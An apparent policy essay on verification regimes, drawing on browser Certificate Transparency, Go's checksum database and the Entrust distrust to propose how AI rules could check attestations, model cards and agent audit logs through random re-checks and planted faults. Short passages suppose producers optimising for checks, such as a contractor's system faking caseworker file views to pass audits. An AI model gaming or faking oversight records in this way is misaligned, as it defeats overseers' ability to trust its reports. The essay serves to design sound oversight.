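Web browsers and some programming tools do not continue unless a check succeeds, whereas the EU's AI Office can choose when to test a developer's claims. The makers of these browsers and tools have run such checks for years and published figures and accounts of their mistakes. There is little comparable experience with AI rules, so the case for copying these methods rests partly on analogy.

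### Browsers that refuse unlogged certificates

In 2011, a certificate authority wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran. Engineers then developed public logs of certificates, like those where the 1.1.1.1 certificates later appeared. An authority that submits a certificate to a log gets back a signed promise to publish it, typically within 24 hours. The authority usually embeds this promise in the certificate, so a browser can check the promise without contacting the log.

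Stark, Sleevi and colleagues describe in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* how Google's Chrome browser came to require these promises. Most of the team worked at Google. In 2015, Chrome stopped showing the company name for certificates with extra identity checks if they lacked the promises. In 2016, it began blocking new unlogged certificates from Symantec, an authority with a record of issuing improper certificates. From late July 2018, it blocked every unlogged public certificate issued after that April.

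In the week ending 2 September 2018, the requirement covered 42.6% of Chrome's encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Chrome therefore blocked about 0.2% of all its encrypted connections. Google announced the 2015 rule in September 2013, but most authorities began embedding promises in the affected certificates only in the month before it took effect.

Stark and colleagues credit the low error rate partly to the gradual introduction and partly to the fact that only a few authorities had to act, while most website owners did nothing. An earlier protection, key pinning, required each owner to configure it. Owners found it hard to get right, few used it, and Chrome decided to drop it.

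Although only 0.2% of connections were blocked, most of the blocked sites were probably genuine. Eight of the ten sites that caused the most errors that week belonged to governments, and all ten had certificates without any promises. Users clicked through 49% of these warnings, compared with 28% of all certificate warnings that they could bypass, and some people on Google's help forum had switched browsers. Users of pnpm, the JavaScript package manager, also responded to false blocks by making exceptions. Anyone who writes a rule to refuse by default therefore also has to decide who may override it.

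Old software creates a similar problem because it may not recognise newer logs. Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing the requirement once the browser is 70 days out of date, according to agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. Other apps copied Chrome's list of logs without permission, and Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* reports "severe breakage" in several cases when Google updated the list.

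### What the browser does not check

In Certificate Transparency, a log's promise to publish a website's certificate does not show that the log has published it. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no browser that checks whether the certificate is in the log, partly because asking the log would reveal which site the user was visiting. They modelled the system in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks or proves that the model has none. If the logs are honest, the system can identify whoever is responsible for a false certificate. A dishonest log can prevent this by promising to publish a certificate and then leaving it out. In the model, auditing like Chrome's removes the need to assume that logs are honest.

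Browser makers can also announce a check that does not fully work. Firefox began requiring the promises on desktop computers in February 2025 and on Android in November, according to Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025). A user then found a possible gap by visiting a single test site that deliberately sends no promises. The desktop browser refused the site, but the Android version loaded it, according to *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, an unconfirmed report on Mozilla's Bugzilla.

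### Go's checksum database

The Go programming language uses a similar log for software packages, which it calls modules. Each Go project keeps a file with the hashes of the modules it has downloaded, so the download tool can detect a module that has changed. Hockman (2019), in *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched*, explains that the first time a project downloads a module, the file has no earlier hash to compare. Someone could then send one user a doctored copy, as the Notepad++ attackers did.

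Since 2019, the Go tool has looked up each new module in a public database that gives everyone the same hash for that module. It also checks proofs that the entry is in the database's log and that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. Users can turn off the lookup, but Go's source code still requires it when the tool downloads a new version of Go itself.

The database shows that everyone is getting the same code, which makes it difficult to attack one user secretly, but it doesn't show that the code is safe.

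The check itself has had faults. In May 2026, the Go project disclosed that its tool treated a database reply with no entry for the module as a pass (Go vulnerability record, 2026). Some users reach the database through a proxy, a server that passes requests on. A malicious proxy could send such a reply and get the tool to accept a doctored download, even though it could not forge the signed hashes. In August, the Go Security team's *Vulnerabilities in golang.org/x/mod* (2026) announced fixes for two more flaws, one of which let a malicious proxy forge parts of the log's proof.

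One of Go's tests supplies a wrong hash and requires the tool to stop with a security error. That test would not catch a tool that accepts an empty answer. Software that checks an AI register could have the same fault. If a hospital's software looks up whether a model has a valid audit and gets an empty reply, it should refuse the model, and its testers should include an empty reply among the faults they plant.

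### Browser makers as gatekeepers

Each major browser maker uses a root programme to decide which certificate authorities to trust. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, observes that when a log reveals a bad authority, only browser makers can act, by blocking it. Blocking the authority protects even users who have never heard of it.

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome would show a full-page warning to users who visited a site with an Entrust certificate issued after 11 November. Older certificates would keep working until they expired, so website owners had time to move to another authority. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) said Entrust was disappointed and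 committed to improving.

Mozilla had asked Entrust for a public report on its failures and its plans to correct them. On 31 July, Wilson (2024) announced in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Firefox would reject Entrust certificates issued after 30 November. Wilson wrote that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had made in 2020 and then broken. Mozilla wanted commitments that outsiders could measure. It accepted an arrangement in which Entrust would vet customers for another certificate authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any mistakes.

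The case shows that a gatekeeper can exclude an established producer without causing an immediate crisis for the producer's customers. But exclusion was a slow remedy, because Google acted only after six years of problems.

Programs that copied Mozilla's list did not necessarily copy the cut-off date Mozilla set for Entrust certificates, because the usual file format has no place for one. Ayer, in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, surveyed prominent non-browser programs that use the list and predicted that most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. A public agency that copied another agency's list of approved AI systems could make the same mistake if the list left out conditions such as the approved version or use.

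Ayer also points out that an authority could evade the cut-off by putting an earlier issue date on a new certificate. A limit on the expiry date would be harder to evade. No certificate could last more than 398 days at the time, so Firefox could have rejected any Entrust certificate that expired after 2 January 2026. Producers will adapt to whatever a verifier measures, so a rule should test something they can't easily change.

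### When the gatekeeper is the problem

Gatekeepers can have conflicts of interest. Google runs both Chrome's root programme and a certificate authority, so it judges its own competitors. Publishing the evidence makes favouritism easier to detect. Mozilla, for example, discusses authorities' failures on a public mailing list. Having several gatekeepers can also protect some users from one gatekeeper's bad decision. When Fina issued its certificates for 1.1.1.1, Microsoft trusted Fina, but the other major browser makers did not.

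Governments can also limit a gatekeeper's discretion. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) says that Firefox, from version 153, supports a type of website certificate required by EU law. Such a law could stop a browser maker from unfairly excluding a certificate authority, but it could also stop it from excluding one it has good reason to distrust.

No one in AI has the position that browser makers have on the web. An online marketplace for AI models or a large public buyer could refuse products whose evidence fails a check, but the comparison is loose. Website owners can switch to another authority's certificate and keep the same website, while a hospital that has built its procedures around one AI model can't replace it so easily. Excluding that model would therefore be more disruptive, which makes the threat less believable. A marketplace also earns money from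 the models it sells, so it may hesitate to exclude a popular one. A public buyer that doesn't share in the sales has less reason to hesitate.

### Random re-checks

Chrome can check the signed timestamp from a certificate log every time, because each check takes about a millisecond. Repeating an AI developer's safety tests may take days of expert work, so a verifier can repeat only a few. Choosing those few at random makes the checks more effective, because developers can't know in advance which claims the verifier will check.

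Chrome randomly samples connections to check whether operators of Certificate Transparency logs have added certificates as promised. Replying to Lehmkuhl's (2024) *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, the Chrome engineer Chris Thompson said that the browser samples one in 10,000 connections. The audits had found cases where operators had not kept their promises. A second engineer, Joe DeBlasio, said the audits worked for detecting unintended errors but were not effective against a targeted attack.

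The arithmetic supports DeBlasio's point. If Chrome sampled each connection independently, it would have a 95% chance of detecting a bad certificate used on 30,000 connections, but only a 0.1% chance of detecting one used on ten. The real figures differ because Chrome remembers some earlier choices and limits how many reports a user's browser can send.

Someone also has to respond to the alerts. Acer (2025) says in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* that Chrome's security engineers take turns handling them and aim to respond within 24 hours. Without a filter and a person on duty, people can receive hundreds of routine alerts, as Cloudflare's customers did.

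The need to hide which sites people visit limits how far Chrome can extend the audits. Each query hides the visited site among other possibilities, but Lehmkuhl calculated that often only two would be plausible, because most people visit popular sites. DeBlasio agreed and thought the risk small at the current sampling rate, but said it would prevent Chrome from sampling more often. Lehmkuhl suggested sampling one in 2,500 connections to the less popular sites that make up 5% of visits. This would check those sites four times as often for about 15% more work, but would need stronger methods of hiding the queries.

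### How many claims to re-check

Suppose a share *p* of a large set of claims is false, and a verifier re-checks *n* claims chosen at random. The chance that none of the *n* is false is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have at least a 95% chance of catching a false claim, the verifier needs to choose *n* large enough that this chance is 0.05 or less.

If 5% of claims are false, a verifier needs to re-check 59 randomly chosen claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. If 1% are false, the verifier needs to re-check 299. Both numbers assume that a re-check always detects a false claim. If re-checks detect only half of the false claims, the verifier has to halve the rate of false claims used in the calculation.

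| Share of claims that are false | Re-checks needed if each always detects a false claim | Re-checks needed if each detects half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

This result is useful for regulators with few staff because the number of re-checks they need barely depends on the number of claims. A regulator needs about 299 whether it oversees 30,000 claims or 30 million. It needs fewer for a small set. If five of 100 claims are false, for example, 45 re-checks are enough.

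Catching one false claim is much easier than catching them all. If 100 of 10,000 claims are false, re-checking a sample of 299 will find three of them on average and miss 97. The sample's value therefore depends on whether a discovery triggers a wider search and whether the prospect of being caught deters producers from making false claims, as it seems to have deterred Gujarat's pollution auditors.

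The verifier also has to draw the sample from a complete list. An AI developer that supplies the list can leave out its false claims, and no number of re-checks will find them. The assumption about detection is the other weak point, and planted faults help by showing what share of false claims the checkers catch.

### Records that someone checked

Re-checks can test verifiers as well as producers, but only if verifiers record what they did. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes such a record for the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that lets people prove facts about themselves, such as their age. The EU has rules for certifying the wallets. The shops and public services that accept these proofs must check them, but Sokolov found no common evidence that would show which version of a service's software checked the proof in a particular transaction.

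Under the proposal, the service's software issues a receipt for each decision. The receipt records the service, the versions of the software and its policy, a hash of the input, the result and, for a refusal, a standard reason. The 17 possible reasons have a fixed order, so that two programs faced with the same set of faults report the same reason. Some reasons concern the request, such as a service asking for more data than it registered for. Others concern the proof, such as an invalid signature. The last three concern what happens afterwards, such as the service using data the person had not approved.

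An authorised outsider could run the same input through the same version and see whether the result matches. Sokolov tested the rules on 36 invented transactions with three programs, and all 108 results were as expected. This is a weak test because Sokolov wrote all three programs and gave them ready-made facts, such as whether a signature was valid, instead of real signatures to verify. It shows that programs can apply the rules consistently, but not that services would check real proofs correctly.

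A service could issue a receipt without having checked anything, so somebody would have to rerun the checks behind a sample of receipts and test the service with invalid proofs. Otherwise, the receipts would be more evidence that nobody verifies. They could also become a second store of personal data, so Sokolov recommends replacing names with hashes and short-lived references, and making detailed reasons available only to authorised investigators.

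### Five decisions for an AI rule

An AI rule that requires an artifact could also settle who checks it and what follows. Its authors would need to make five decisions, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. *Who relies on the artifact, and who verifies it.* In Diekmann's laboratory games, pairs did better when it was obvious who should act. Applying this to AI is an analogy.
2. *What exactly the check is.* The rule should give the reference value and treat a missing answer as a failure. Go's flaw and the tests with forged certificates support this for ordinary software. For AI, laboratory tests have shown that attestation checks can catch planted faults.
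3. *Who pays.* Gujarat's auditors reported more truthfully when a central fund paid them, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the subject was pollution.
4. *What happens when the check fails or can't be made.* Chrome's refusals and the exclusion of Entrust show that penalties can be automatic or gradual. Applying them to AI is an analogy.
5. *How someone will measure the checking.* The evidence here comes from an AI rule. New York State's Comptroller re-examined hiring audits that the city had already reviewed, and found many more potential violations.

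These decisions depend on the artifact. Software can fully check a hardware attestation, but chip makers use different formats. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier needs separate code for each kind of chip, and that a bug in any of this code can compromise the whole verifier, so verifiers can't support every chip. In the paper's design, each attestation comes with a small program for checking it, which the verifier runs in isolation. The verifier then reports the program's hash, and the relying party must compare it with a reference value, because a dishonest producer could otherwise supply a program that approves everything. For one type of AMD chip, the design added less than 3 milliseconds to a check when the verifier used faster cryptographic code.

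An agent's log is harder to check because the party under scrutiny usually keeps it. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) gives the example of a company's AI agent that renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees a valid request, but not what the employee told the agent to do. The company can supply a log, but the provider would be relying on the company's own account. Li and Xia propose, but have not tested, a scheme for recording who issued each piece of evidence, who relies on it, how to check it, and what happens if the records conflict.

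The table applies the five decisions to three invented claims.

| | Hardware attestation | Model card | Agent's audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A hospital's AI service is running the approved model | The model answers 80% of a certain kind of medical question correctly | A caseworker approved every benefit payment that the agent stopped |
| Relying party | The hospital | Public buyers | A city's benefits office |
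| Verifier | The hospital's own software | A laboratory that the buyers appoint | The city's auditors |
| Check | Signature, reference value and freshness, for every session | New questions of the same kind, with the developer's stated settings | A random sample of stopped payments, compared with the city's own records |
| Who pays | The hospital | Developers, through a common fund | The contractor that runs the agent, through a fixed fee to the city |
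| On failure | The software sends no patient data, and staff use another procedure | Buyers disregard the score until the developer explains the difference | The office resumes the payment, and repeated failures suspend the agent |
| How to measure the checking | Present an attestation for the wrong model | Give the laboratory a model whose score is already known | Add false log entries to the auditors' sample |
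| Support | Laboratory tests of AI attestations; automatic refusal is an analogy with browsers | Random re-testing and central payment come from the pollution trial | Comparing records has exposed false reports elsewhere, but the full procedure is untested |

The middle column is the most vulnerable to producers who optimise for the check, so it requires new questions. Because these may be harder or easier than the old ones, the laboratory should also run them on models with known scores.

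### The agent's log in detail

Suppose a contractor's AI agent reviews a city's benefit payments and stops 20,000 of them a year. A caseworker must approve each stop first, and the contractor logs the approvals. The benefits office relies on this log but may not want to find problems in its own programme. The rule therefore requires the city's auditors, who report to the council, to check the log.

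Every month, the auditors choose 25 stopped payments at random from the city's payment system. They don't choose from the contractor's log, because a stopped payment might be missing from it. For each payment, they take four steps:

1. Find the log entry. If there is none, the check has failed.
2. Verify the entry's signature and its link to the entry before it, and compare the log with the copy of its latest hash that the city collected the previous month.
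3. Confirm that the approval came before the agent stopped the payment.
4. Look in the city's login records to see whether the named caseworker opened the file before approving, and for how long.

The fourth step is the most informative because it uses a record that the contractor doesn't control, but it can't show that the caseworker thought about the decision. A second caseworker could therefore decide a few cases again each month without seeing the first decisions.

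The auditors check 300 payments over a year. If 1% of the approvals are false and the checks always detect them, the auditors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In one month, the chance is only 22%. If a faulty update raised the share of false approvals to 5%, the chance of finding one would be 72% in the first month and 92% after two. If the city can't wait two months to learn of such a fault, it needs a larger sample.

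At 20 minutes each, the checks take 100 hours a year. If an auditor's time costs €60 an hour, the total is €6,000, or 30 cents for each stopped payment. The contractor pays this as a fixed fee, whatever the auditors find. A small town without auditors could pay a neighbouring city's auditors to do the work.

When a check fails, the office resumes that payment immediately and the auditors examine 59 more from the same month. If they find another false approval, the agent can't stop any payments until the contractor has fixed the problem. The city will make some improper payments in the meantime, but otherwise people would go without money because of an approval that may never have happened. The city could follow Chrome's example and start by reporting failures for three months without suspending the agent, to give the contractor time to correct honest mistakes.

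The contractor will learn the four steps and may design its system to satisfy them. For example, the system might automatically open each file on the caseworker's screen and leave it open for a minute. The auditors can respond by changing some of the outside evidence from year to year, for instance by interviewing caseworkers about recent decisions.

The contractor may also object that the log reveals how its agent works. The auditors need only the entries for the payments in their sample, the hashes that link them to the rest of the log, and the total number of entries. The contractor can keep the agent's instructions and internal reasoning confidential unless a failure makes them relevant.

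A supervisor adds 60 false cases to the auditors' work over the year to measure how many they catch. Some have no log entry, some have an approval dated after the payment stopped, and some name a caseworker who was on leave. These cases take another 20 hours. If the auditors catch 54 of the 60, or 90%, the annual sample has to rise from 299 to 332 to keep the same chance of finding a false approval when 1% of approvals are false.

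The auditors also keep a receipt for every check, listing the payment's reference number, the procedure version and the result of each step. Each year, another public auditor repeats 30 of the checks. The city publishes how many payments the agent stopped, how many the auditors checked, how many planted and real faults they found, and what the office did about them. If the auditors find no real faults for two years but keep catching the planted ones, the council has some reason to reduce the sample. If they also miss the planted ones, the council should change the procedure or the auditors before it reduces the sample.
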